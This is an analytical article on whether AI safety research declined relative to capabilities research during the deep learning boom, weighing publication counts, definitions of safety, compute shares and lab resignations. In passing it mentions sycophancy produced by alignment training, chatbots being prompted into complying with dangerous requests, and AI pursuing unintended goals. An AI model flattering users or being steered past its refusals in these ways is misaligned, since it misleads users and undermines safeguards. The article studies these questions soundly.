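# Did AI safety research shrink relative to capabilities research during the deep learning boom?

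## The claim and how it can be tested

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Capabilities research aims mainly to make them do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Since the early 2010s, when a technique called deep learning began to dominate the field, scientists, journalists and former company staff have often said that safety research declined, or that capabilities research advanced far ahead of it. These claims differ in meaning, and some are more about machines or company promises than research.

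Deep learning builds AI systems from neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters a little after each error until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes rules for the task or chooses what any single parameter stands for.

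Most accounts start the boom in 2012, with a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 categories. Geoffrey Hinton and his students entered a network with 60 million parameters and beat the best earlier error rate by about ten percentage points, according to *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), a history on the website of France's data protection authority. Hinton was not a computer vision specialist, and the specialists had spent a decade refining their own methods.

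Language models, which learn to predict text and can then write it, came next. OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019. Four years later, as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) points out, deep learning systems could write software and generate photorealistic scenes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 2025 and 2026 attention had moved to agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. In a December 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025), Hinton said that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months.

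### Opacity, neglect and drift

One complaint is that older AI could explain its conclusions and deep learning gave that up. The usual example is MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons from rules supplied by human experts) that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It could print the chain of inferences behind its advice. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) write in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that classic AI was easy to retrace but handled uncertainty badly, and that applications became "increasingly successful, but increasingly opaque" with statistical learning.

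Berkouk and his co-authors show the difference with a toy program for telling cats from giraffes. A programmer who knows that giraffes have long necks writes code that answers "giraffe" when the neck makes up more than 30 percent of the body, so neck length explains each answer. A neural network trained on the same photographs may do better, but it contains no quantity that a person put there on purpose. David Gunning, who ran a programme on the problem at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had the same worry. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), he told prospective contractors that machine-learning models were "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". His chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, as Nautilus described it, showed deep networks as the least understandable of modern methods. He marked the explainability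 axis "notional", so the chart reflects a belief that many experts shared rather than measured data.

This complaint is partly right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the DARPA programme, describes a first generation of explainable systems in the 1970s and 1980s whose builders wanted them to state their own goals and strategies in words. But the past was less transparent than the complaint suggests. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. French public bodies often cannot explain the results of their simple rule-based calculations, according to a 2023 report that Berkouk and colleagues cite, because the code is decades old and programmers have added each change in the law on top of the last. Neural networks were also opaque long before 2012. According to Scientific American, a network that Dean Pomerleau used to steer a van in 1991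 went wrong at a bridge. He discovered only after extensive testing that it had been using the roadside grass to find the direction of the road.

Deep learning systems can become harder to understand even as more people than ever try to understand them, so their opacity doesn't show that safety research shrank. Showing that would require counting the research.

A different complaint is that safety was neglected, with money and talent going into capabilities while safety grew little or not at all. Hinton told CBS News that companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety research, a much larger fraction than they do now. Jan Brauner, a computer scientist at Oxford, said in a University of Oxford press release that the AI world was pushing capabilities forward "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". The technology critic Tristan Harris, on a podcast summarised in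 Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, repeated a figure he attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: $2,000 goes into making AI more powerful for every dollar that goes into making it safe. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error".

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) is the most authoritative statement of the complaint that AI safety research is neglected. It has 25 authors, including Russell and Brauner, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper says that "AI safety research is lagging" and estimates that safety makes up 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical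 use.

The evidence for the 1 to 3 percent figure is narrower than its fame suggests. Bengio and colleagues took it from a 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and from the online research almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which is a CSET project. One of the 25 authors, Ashwin Acharya, had also co-written the CSET report. The sources are therefore not independent. The figure also covers only one date, so it is consistent with a share that had risen from half a percent or fallen from 10 percent. And it measures publications, whereas the proposed third is a share of budgets, so the difference between the two is not the shortfall.

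The people above all describe a gap between safety and capabilities research, and none of them says safety research is shrinking. Most think the gap is dangerous whether or not it is widening.

People who complain of drift more specifically accuse laboratories founded on safety concerns of turning to products. OpenAI is nearly always the example. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) says it began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose staff worried deeply about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and that it became great "by selling its soul". Among insiders, Jan Leike did the most to spread this view. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Lawfare also reports his complaint that the team had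 been "struggling for compute", and notes that OpenAI dissolved it almost as soon as he and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever had left. In August, another Fortune article (2024) listed eight more departures, including the co-founder John Schulman. Hinton has since made the same charge against the whole industry, telling Fortune that for the companies' owners "what's driving the research is short-term profits".

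The paper *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes corporate research teams merging with product teams and companies keeping more of their findings internal. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The report card's reviewers accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on their safety commitments.

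Resignations and weakened pledges are evidence about how a company is run, but poor evidence about how much safety research is being done. A researcher who moves from one laboratory to another lowers the first one's headcount but not the field's, and a company can break a promise about when it will pause while hiring more safety staff. A company can also do more safety research but publish less of it, so a count of papers would show a decline even though the research had grown.

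### What counts as safety

Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from how people define safety research. Narrow safety is work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), misuse and loss of control. Broad safety also includes work on robustness, reliability, uncertainty and explanation for any AI system, even a program that reads X-rays.

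The choice between narrow and broad safety affects how a count treats research on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone has designed the input to make it fail. An attack on an image classifier might alter a few pixels, while an attack on a chatbot might use a prompt that gets it to comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. A paper on the chatbot attack plausibly belongs to narrow safety, but a paper on the pixel attack belongs only to broad safety. A count that includes pixel-attack papers will therefore give a different history of the 2010s from one that excludes them.

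Explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability overlap, and the terms are often used interchangeably. XAI covers methods that give people reasons for a system's outputs. Gunning had in mind an end user who depends on the system, such as an analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pass on. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model works inside, whether or not users see the result. A method can give a user a satisfying, plausible reason that misdescribes the model's computation. The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) called interpretability "important and slippery" and complained that many authors declare their models interpretable without justifying the claim.

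Alignment training makes a model follow intended goals or preferences. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Responsible AI is a category in the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report on the field. It covers fairness, privacy, transparency, and security and safety. The 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), also includes governance and finds that benchmarking of such qualities is not keeping up with AI's advance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) instead classifies fairness and privacy as ethics, and limits safety to subjects such as interpretability, alignment training and robustness. A paper on protecting patients' data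 in a hospital model would therefore count as responsible AI under Stanford's definition but not as safety under the other. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which puts safety at about 2 percent of AI research, uses a broad definition, relying on a machine-learning classifier whose makers "tried to capture everything in the ballpark".

### Decline, share and growth

Even with a fixed definition, "safety research shrank" can mean three things, each of which can be tested separately. An absolute decline means fewer safety papers, people or dollars than before. A falling share means that safety makes up a smaller part of some total. Slower growth means that safety research grew by a smaller factor than capabilities research did. A reliable count of safety research over time is enough to test for an absolute decline. Testing for a falling share also requires counting the total, and testing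 for slower growth requires counting capabilities research, which is usually harder than counting safety research.

Safety research can grow while its share of the field shrinks. In a hypothetical field, researchers publish 5,000 papers in the starting year, of which 100 concern safety, 2,000 concern capabilities, and 2,900 concern neither (they apply existing AI to crop yields, say, or prove theorems). Ten years later, they publish 30,000 papers, of which 300 concern safety. Safety papers have tripled, but total papers have grown sixfold, so the safety share has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent. In general, the share is multiplied by the growth factor of safety papers divided by the growth factor of all papers, which here is three divided by six, or one half.

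Whether safety also lost ground to capabilities depends on what filled the rest of the 30,000. The table gives two possibilities.

| | Starting year | Ten years later, if capabilities boomed | Ten years later, if applications boomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Capabilities papers | 2,000 | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| Other AI papers | 2,900 | 13,700 | 24,700 |
| All AI papers | 5,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
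| Safety share of all AI papers | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Capabilities papers per safety paper | 20 | 53 | 17 |

If the boom was in capabilities research, safety fell behind on both relative measures. If it was in applications, safety's share of all papers still halved, but safety papers tripled while capabilities papers grew 2.5-fold. The share alone would therefore wrongly suggest that safety had fallen behind capabilities. A pessimist could still point out that the gap between the two widened from 1,900 papers to 4,700.

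Adding the two years together hides these changes. It gives 400 safety papers among 35,000, a pooled share of 1.1 percent, with no sign that the share halved. It is also possible to see a relative gain where there is none. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a laboratory divides its computing power. In the model, the total doubles every six months. A safety team with a constant 5 percent share therefore has twice as much computing power after six months, but the amount used for everything else has doubled too.

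### Safety as a share of what

Papers are the easiest to count and cover the longest period. But paper counts leave out research that companies don't publish, and they give a workshop note the same weight as a project that occupied fifty people for a year. The number of researchers is a better measure of effort, if someone can decide who to include. Surveys often convert part-time work into full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person. A company's total staff is a worse measure because it includes people in sales and law. Research budgets come closest to what Bengio and colleagues had in mind. Spending on data centres is far larger than any other spending, but much of it pays for answering customers' questions, and a safety team that uses little computing power will look negligible by this measure even if its work is good.

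The choice can change the answer by more than any plausible trend. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 puts safety at about 0.05 percent of the combined spending. The range of 1 to 3 percent for publications is 20 to 60 times higher. Both figures circulate as evidence of the same neglect, and both could be right, because a dollar and a paper are different units and the two estimates need not define safety alike. (The dollar figure reaches the public third-hand, without a breakdown, so it deserves less weight.)

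The same problem arises with computing power, or compute. In Gan's reference case, which is assumed rather than measured, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety then gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute. Hinton has endorsed two proposals that sound alike, one giving safety a third of all compute and the other a third of the research budget. On Gan's assumptions, if customers kept their 45 percent, a third of all compute would be three-fifths of research compute, which makes the first proposal far more radical. CBS News asked the laboratories it had mentioned what share of compute they use for safety research, and none gave a number.

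The share of compute promised to safety also depends on when the total is measured. Lawfare describes OpenAI's 2023 promise to the Superalignment team as 20 percent of its computing resources. Gan gives the more exact terms, 20 percent of the compute the company had secured up to that point, spread over four years. If the company's total compute later grew eightfold, the full promised amount would be 2.5 percent of it.

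### Work that serves both aims

All of these ratios assume that people can distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but much work is both. When Pomerleau found out what his network was responding to, he explained a dangerous failure and learned how to build a better driving system. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure compute but have more difficulty telling which kind of research it supports, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

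Bengio and colleagues argue that problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers need dedicated effort. They grant that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, but say that others do not or even get worse. They therefore disagree with people who conclude, from the overlap between safety and capabilities research, that progress in capabilities will deliver safety along the way. If Bengio and colleagues are right, the distinction between the two kinds of research is worth keeping even though many papers belong to both.

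Alignment training is the hardest case to classify. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and OpenAI used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, a conversational product that people would pay for. It can also have harmful side effects such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* faults alignment research for overlooking. Safety research at the companies that critics accuse of abandoning it will appear to grow quickly after 2022 if all such work counts as safety, but much more slowly if the same papers count as product development.

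## Counts across the whole research literature

The broadest counts of safety research come from ETO, the Georgetown project behind one of the two sources for the 1 to 3 percent estimate. ETO searches for safety articles in a database that covers every academic field, so its counts don't depend on anyone's choice of conferences or journals. The counts are good evidence that safety's share of AI research rose between 2017 and 2022, but much weaker evidence of how large that share was. ETO's published figures also leave out the first five years of the boom.

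### How ETO finds safety articles

ETO's *Documentation* describes the database, the Merged Academic Corpus, which has records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. That is too many to read, so ETO's staff wrote a definition of safety research, applied it by hand to a sample, and trained a machine-learning classifier to label the rest as they would.

ETO's published definition covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once people are using them. It includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and monitoring and control. It also includes research on systems that cooperate well with people, which brings in a good deal of robotics. It excludes research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and most work on privacy. Policy papers are less likely to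 count, as are articles that present better benchmark scores as critical evidence of their value. ETO's safety total therefore probably omits many papers that serve both safety and capabilities.

Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition and agreed with the first reader 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword matches, to label a larger training set automatically, and trained the classifier on those rough labels. When ETO tested the classifier against the staff's decisions, staff had also marked 73.1 percent of the articles it flagged as safety research (precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the articles staff had marked as safety research (recall).

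The classifier's precision across the whole literature could be quite different from its precision on the test articles. ETO's scores imply that about 30 percent of the test articles concerned safety, compared with 2 or 3 percent of all AI articles, and false positives reduce precision more when safety articles are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, it would add 12,000 false safety articles, two-fifths of the total that ETO reported. Such errors would make safety research look bigger than it is, but they wouldn't make it appear to grow faster, because they would increase only as fast as AI articles in general, which grew more slowly than the articles ETO flagged.

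The use of publication dates is a bigger concern for measuring trends. Some of the 83 rules used an article's publication year, because ETO's staff thought it would help separate safety work from unrelated work. If those rules treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth may reflect the staff's expectations. This would probably exaggerate the rise, though perhaps only slightly, since most of the rules were about words.

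ETO's counts also omit anything missing from its sources. They include only articles with an English title or abstract, and ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the online tool that displays the counts, says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get. The counts also exclude research that companies and armed forces do not publish. Counts for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete because new articles take time to appear in the databases.

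### The 2 percent figure

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, growth of 315 percent over that period, and a safety share of "only 2%" of AI research. A year later, ETO reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, growth of 312 percent, and a share still at about 2 percent. The latest data cover 2019 to 2024.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Safety share of AI articles | US share of safety articles |
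|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | US 66%, China 365%, India 1,481% | about 3% (calculated) | 21% |

The 2 percent figure appears to be a pooled share, with six years of safety articles divided by six years of AI articles, so it does not show whether the share changed during those years, although the headlines alone suggest that it stood still. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the total for the same database and years at about 1.2 million articles. Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5 percent. The percentages that ETO reports for subfields such as computer vision suggest a slightly larger total, which would lower the share to about 2.4 percent and explain why it was rounded to 2. The national figures that Semafor reported from ETO's research are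 also pooled. Safety made up 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, and 1 percent of Chinese papers.

Safety's share of AI articles rose from 2017 to 2022 because safety articles grew faster than AI articles as a whole. The number of safety articles grew by 315 percent, to 4.15 times its 2017 level, while the number of all AI articles grew by 121 percent, to 2.21 times its 2017 level. Dividing 4.15 by 2.21 gives 1.88, so safety's share was 88 percent higher in 2022 than in 2017.

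Finding the actual share in each year takes an assumption, because ETO's posts give totals and growth rates but no yearly counts. The simplest is that both kinds of article grew at a constant rate. Safety articles then multiplied by 1.329 each year (the fifth root of 4.15) and AI articles by 1.172 (the fifth root of 2.21). If x is the number of safety articles in 2017, the six years add up to

x × (1 + 1.329 + 1.329² + 1.329³ + 1.329⁴ + 1.329⁵) = 13.7x.

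Setting 13.7x equal to 30,000 gives about 2,200 safety articles in 2017. The same calculation for all AI articles gives about 130,000.

| Year | Safety articles (estimated) | All AI articles (estimated) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
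| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |

If each count instead rose by a constant number of articles per year, the share would go from 1.6 to 2.9 percent. Under either assumption, the share started below 2 percent and ended near 3 percent.

Real yearly totals of AI papers would be better, but the available series are a poor match for ETO's safety count. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 2016 to 2024 and draws on the same database. However, its world total is a sum of national totals, so a paper with authors in two countries counts twice and a paper with no recorded affiliation isn't counted. The definition has also changed since the previous version, *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered 2015 to 2023 and included papers in Chinese. The current version leaves those out unless they have an English title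 or abstract.

Such changes had a large effect on the AI Index's totals, which also came from Georgetown. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put the world's AI publications in English and Chinese at 200,000 in 2010 and 496,010 in 2021. The next year, the AI Index's *Chapter 1* (2024) gave about 88,000 for 2010 and just over 240,000 for 2022. The same number of safety papers would be less than half as large a share of the older totals as of the newer ones.

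The two editions agree much more closely on growth, which was about 2.5-fold over eleven years in one and 2.7-fold over twelve in the other. These figures allow a rough check on the rise in safety's share. AI publications would have had to at least quadruple between 2017 and 2022 for that share to have stayed flat or fallen. On the newer totals, the world would then have published fewer than 60,000 AI papers in 2017, well below the number for 2010. That is implausible, so the rise in safety's share doesn't depend on ETO's own total for AI.

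Safety research is also cited more than its share of articles suggests. ETO found that the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety articles therefore received about 5 percent of all citations to AI articles. Citation counts partly reflect how popular a topic is, not just the merit of the work, and a few safety topics have been very popular.

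### Safety compared with particular kinds of AI research

Safety could make up a rising share of all AI articles without gaining on capabilities research, because the total also includes many applications of AI. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of all AI research in English, applied AI to medicine. But safety articles also grew faster between 2017 and 2022 than articles in each of the large subfields that ETO tracks. Computer vision grew 121 percent, natural language processing 104 percent and robotics 54 percent. Much of the work in these subfields aims at capabilities, so this comparison favours safety.

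But safety research has very likely grown more slowly since 2019 than research on large language models, the subject closest to what most people now mean by the AI race. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent. Of the ten countries that published the most safety articles, only India increased its safety output faster than that. Language models were a small subject in 2019, so almost any established field would look slow beside them. The 130,000 articles presumably also include safety research on language models, along with many papers that just use a chatbot for some task.

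### Countries, and why the releases can't form one series

The tables for 2019 to 2024 allow a separate test of the rising share, country by country. ETO lists the safety articles of the ten leading countries in one table and their AI articles in a matching one. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety share in 2024 relative to 2019 | Pooled safety share |
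|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times | 1.2% |

Safety's share of AI articles rose in all nine countries that appear in both tables, including Canada, Italy, France and Japan. India's very high growth rate comes from a small base. Assuming steady growth, its total works out to about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024.

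Safety's share of AI articles rises more slowly worldwide than in these national figures, because a growing fraction of the articles comes from China and India, where safety's share is less than half of the American one. This shift holds down the world average even while safety's share rises in each country.

The tables also allow estimates of the world totals. If 11,829 safety articles are 21 percent of the total, there were about 56,000 worldwide. China's 459,932 AI articles are 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. The pooled safety share for 2019 to 2024 was therefore about 3 percent, and the familiar figure of 2 percent is out of date even by ETO's own method.

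The three releases can't be read as one series running from 2017 to 2024, so the fall in the US share of safety articles from 40 percent to 30 and then to 21 is not good evidence of an American retreat from safety. A 40 percent share of 30,000 articles is 12,000 for 2017 to 2022, almost the same as the 11,829 US articles for 2019 to 2024. The later total should be clearly larger, because American safety output grew by 66 percent within the later period. Assuming steady growth, the US published about 7,100 safety articles from 2019 to 2022. That leaves 4,900 for 2017 and 2018 together, or nearly 2,500 a year, followed by a drop to 1,500 in 2019. Such a drop is very unlikely when the worldwide count was rising quickly.

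Changes in the data are a better explanation. In August 2025, ETO updated its sources and its method for matching authors to organisations, which it says made its affiliation data more accurate. This could account for much of the fall from 30 to 21 percent. The earlier fall from 40 to 30 is harder to explain. Some of the decline is surely real, since safety research grew more slowly in the United States than in any other country in the top ten, but we can't tell how much from the releases.

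The overall totals are also inconsistent. If 45,000 safety articles round to 2 percent of all AI articles, there were at least 1.8 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023, 600,000 more than ETO reported for 2017 to 2022. The two periods share five of their six years, so unless ETO had added many older articles to the database, the world would have had to publish 600,000 more AI articles in 2023 than in 2017. That would put the 2023 total at around 730,000, more than double the 2022 estimate. ETO must either have enlarged the database or used "about 2%" very loosely.

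Growth rates are more reliable when calculated within a single release, because the same method produced both figures. Mixing releases can make a rise look like a fall. For example, Semafor reported a share of 5 percent for American papers from 2017 to 2021, which is higher than the 4.5 percent for 2019 to 2024, even though the share rose by about a fifth within the later period.

### Older and narrower counts

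Before ETO built its classifier, Toner and Acharya, at the same Georgetown centre, tried a different method in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). They used a map of science that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers concerned AI and at least 5 percent used terms such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" or "reward learning". They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of abstracts from each cluster. Those eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

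Three of the clusters, with 6,154 papers, concern robustness, mostly to adversarial examples (deliberately altered inputs). Two more, with 5,004 papers, concern interpretability. The last three, with 4,039 papers, concern reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from human behaviour or feedback instead of receiving a fixed one. Toner and Acharya were least sure about reward learning. Much of it was about robots that copy a person's movements, and the researchers seemed more interested in making robots responsive to users than in preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals.

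The brief concludes that safety "may make up less than 1 percent of AI research overall". It divides 15,197 papers by the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters that are mostly about AI, which gives 0.8 percent. Like ETO's 2 percent, this is a pooled share. It is lower partly because the method finds only safety papers that cluster together. Toner and Acharya would miss a paper on reward learning that mostly cites ordinary reinforcement-learning research, because it would end up in an ordinary reinforcement-learning cluster. Their clusters also include irrelevant papers, which they estimate in the main text at between 4 and 38 percent of each cluster. An appendix gives higher figures, up to 44 percent, for two of the reward-learning clusters.

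The brief's charts show no sign of a decline in safety research. They begin in 2010, so they are more useful than ETO's releases for the early boom. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers before 2014, the year of the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They grew slowly from about 2015 and very fast from about 2017. Interpretability grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning had a steady flow of papers in the early 2010s and grew less sharply afterwards. A ninth cluster, on the risks and future of AI, grew steadily from 2010, though Toner and Acharya judged only 41 percent of its papers relevant.

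The method, however, is biased towards finding growth. Toner and Acharya took their search terms from recent summaries of safety research, at least two of them from 2018, and screened clusters by reading the titles of papers from the previous five years, so they were bound to find topics that were thriving around 2020. They would probably have missed a line of safety research that had its own vocabulary and citations, flourished in 2010 and died out by 2015. ETO's classifier has a milder form of the same bias, since its makers drew part of their sample from recent articles at safety-relevant conferences and workshops. Both counts can show that today's safety topics have grown, but they can't rule out that older ones shrank.

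For their review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for papers to read. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed citations from 11 influential papers to find important work that had not been peer reviewed. After removing duplicates, they had 2,783 candidates and kept 383, rejecting papers that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

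The number of papers per year in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review has risen increasingly fast since 2016, and they assume that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, an old engineering problem, while the smallest includes the few on existential risk. The review is weaker evidence for the trend than ETO's count because the sample is small, the yearly chart starts only in 2015, and the search ended on 1 November 2023, so the last year is incomplete. Much alignment research first appears in preprints or on forums such as LessWrong, but the review omits most preprints and all forum posts. It supports the conclusion that safety research didn't decline in absolute terms after 2015, but without a matching count of AI papers it can't show whether safety's share of AI research changed.

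### The gap from 2012 to 2016

None of these studies gives yearly counts of both safety papers and AI papers for the first five years of the boom. ETO's published windows start in 2017, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also begin too late. Toner and Acharya chart three areas of safety but compare them with AI research only in the pooled total. Safety's share could therefore have fallen before it rose after 2017. This gap is serious because the claim that deep learning pushed safety aside is partly about those early years.

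An OECD working paper by Stefano Baruffaldi and colleagues, summarised by the think tank ITIF (2020), found that AI publications grew by 10 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 23 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. At those rates, the total rose by about 64 percent between 2012 and 2016, so safety research would have had to grow by about as much to keep its share. Robustness research on adversarial examples started from almost nothing and easily exceeded that growth, but reward learning had a steadier output and may not have. Without the number of papers in each area and year, there is no way to tell whether the gain in robustness research outweighed any shortfall in reward learning.

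The data for a better answer already exist. ETO runs its classifiers on articles from 2010 onwards. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its free Emerging Technology Overlay dataset labels individual works in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, as relevant or not to AI and to AI safety. Anyone could use these labels to calculate AI safety's yearly share of AI research for 2012 to 2016. The result would need some care, because the classifier's keywords suit recent papers better than old ones and some of its training rules depended on the year. A researcher could deal with both problems by reading a few hundred papers from each year to check how often the labels were wrong.

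## Conference papers, workshops and new venues up to 2018

Conference papers cover the early years that ETO's published counts leave out, and some of the records go back to the 1980s, well before the boom. They show no general fall in safety research after 2012. Papers on the ethics of AI were rare at the main AI conferences before 2012 and slightly less rare afterwards. Research on adversarial examples went from nothing to more than a fifth of the most cited machine-learning papers. The longest record has a serious weakness because it counts ethics words in titles, which most technical safety papers don't use.

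### Ethics words in titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers. Of these, 59,352 came from two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), two machine learning conferences (ICML and NeurIPS, known as NIPS until 2018) and two robotics conferences (ICRA and IROS). The rest came from computing journals.

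The 28 search terms included words about morals and duties ("ethics", "moral", "responsibility", "accountability", "rights", "law"), jobs ("workforce", "employment", "unemployment") and prejudice ("machine bias", "racist", "racism"). The rest were "privacy", "security", "society", "sustainability", "humanity", "humane", "sentience" and "fool", along with variants such as "ethical", "secure" and "fooling". Prates and his co-authors dropped words such as "control" and "social" because they mostly turned up in titles about control systems and social networks, and removed false matches by hand.

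Matches were very rare before the boom. The four AI and machine-learning conferences had 19 in total from 1981 to 2005, and never more than four in a year. One of the 19, at AAAI in 1994, is probably "The First Law of Robotics" by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who asked how a software agent could carry out its orders without doing harm. It is plainly a safety paper, but the search would have found it only because of the word "law".

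The number of matches at these four conferences then rose from 11 in 2006–2008 to 14 in 2009–2011, 20 in 2012–2014 and 54 in 2015–2017. Part of the last increase is due to IJCAI, which met every other year until 2015 and every year after that. Without IJCAI, the number still rose, from 9 in each of the first two periods to 15 in the third and 35 in the fourth.

The conferences were growing too, so the share of titles that matched rose much less than the number. AAAI had the most matches, and its yearly rate averaged 0.9 per hundred titles from 2006 to 2011 and 1.0 from 2012 to 2017. Its highest rate was 1.9, in 2011, just before the boom. The other three conferences started lower and gained more, but none of the four reached two per hundred in any of these years.

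The AI Index (2021) extended the count to 2019 and reported the same pattern. The number of papers with ethics words in their titles more than doubled after 2015, but the average number of matches per title stayed low.

Prates and colleagues drew a gloomier conclusion because they also compared the ethics words with "trending" terms such as "deep learning" and "convolutional networks". Use of the trending terms rose sharply in the early 2010s, and they wrote that this was "not accompanied by a substantial increase in ethical concerns". Deep learning titles very likely did grow faster than ethics titles, but the comparison is biased because the researchers chose the trending terms partly from the words that appeared most often in titles. Words picked for their popularity will tend to show a boom, which makes almost any other subject look neglected by comparison.

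They also checked whether searching titles undercounted ethics papers more than papers on other subjects. When an ethics word appeared in a paper's abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the other keywords. A title search therefore undercounts ethics slightly less than other subjects, but it still misses nearly nine in ten of the papers that use an ethics word in the abstract. Searching abstracts should have produced far more matches. Yet the abstract counts peaked at only about 0.01 matches per paper for AAAI (since 1984) and 0.004 for NeurIPS (since 2007), no higher than the title counts. These results are hard to reconcile, and the abstract counts deserve little weight until someone explains the difference.

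### A test of the keywords

Two of the three authors later helped to test the keyword list, and it did badly. Avelar, Audibert and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Ethics in AI with AI*, used titles and abstracts to label a few hundred preprints by hand as related to ethics or not. The keywords found only 45 percent of the ethics papers, and 32 percent of the papers they flagged were unrelated to ethics. The keywords had also picked out the title of a journal paper about a "biased square-law sequential detector", a signal-processing device.

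False matches like this probably explain the strangest numbers in the original study. In a group of IEEE journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, the search returned 33 matches in 1992, about one for every three titles. It is not credible that a third of those papers were about ethics, so the journal counts are best ignored.

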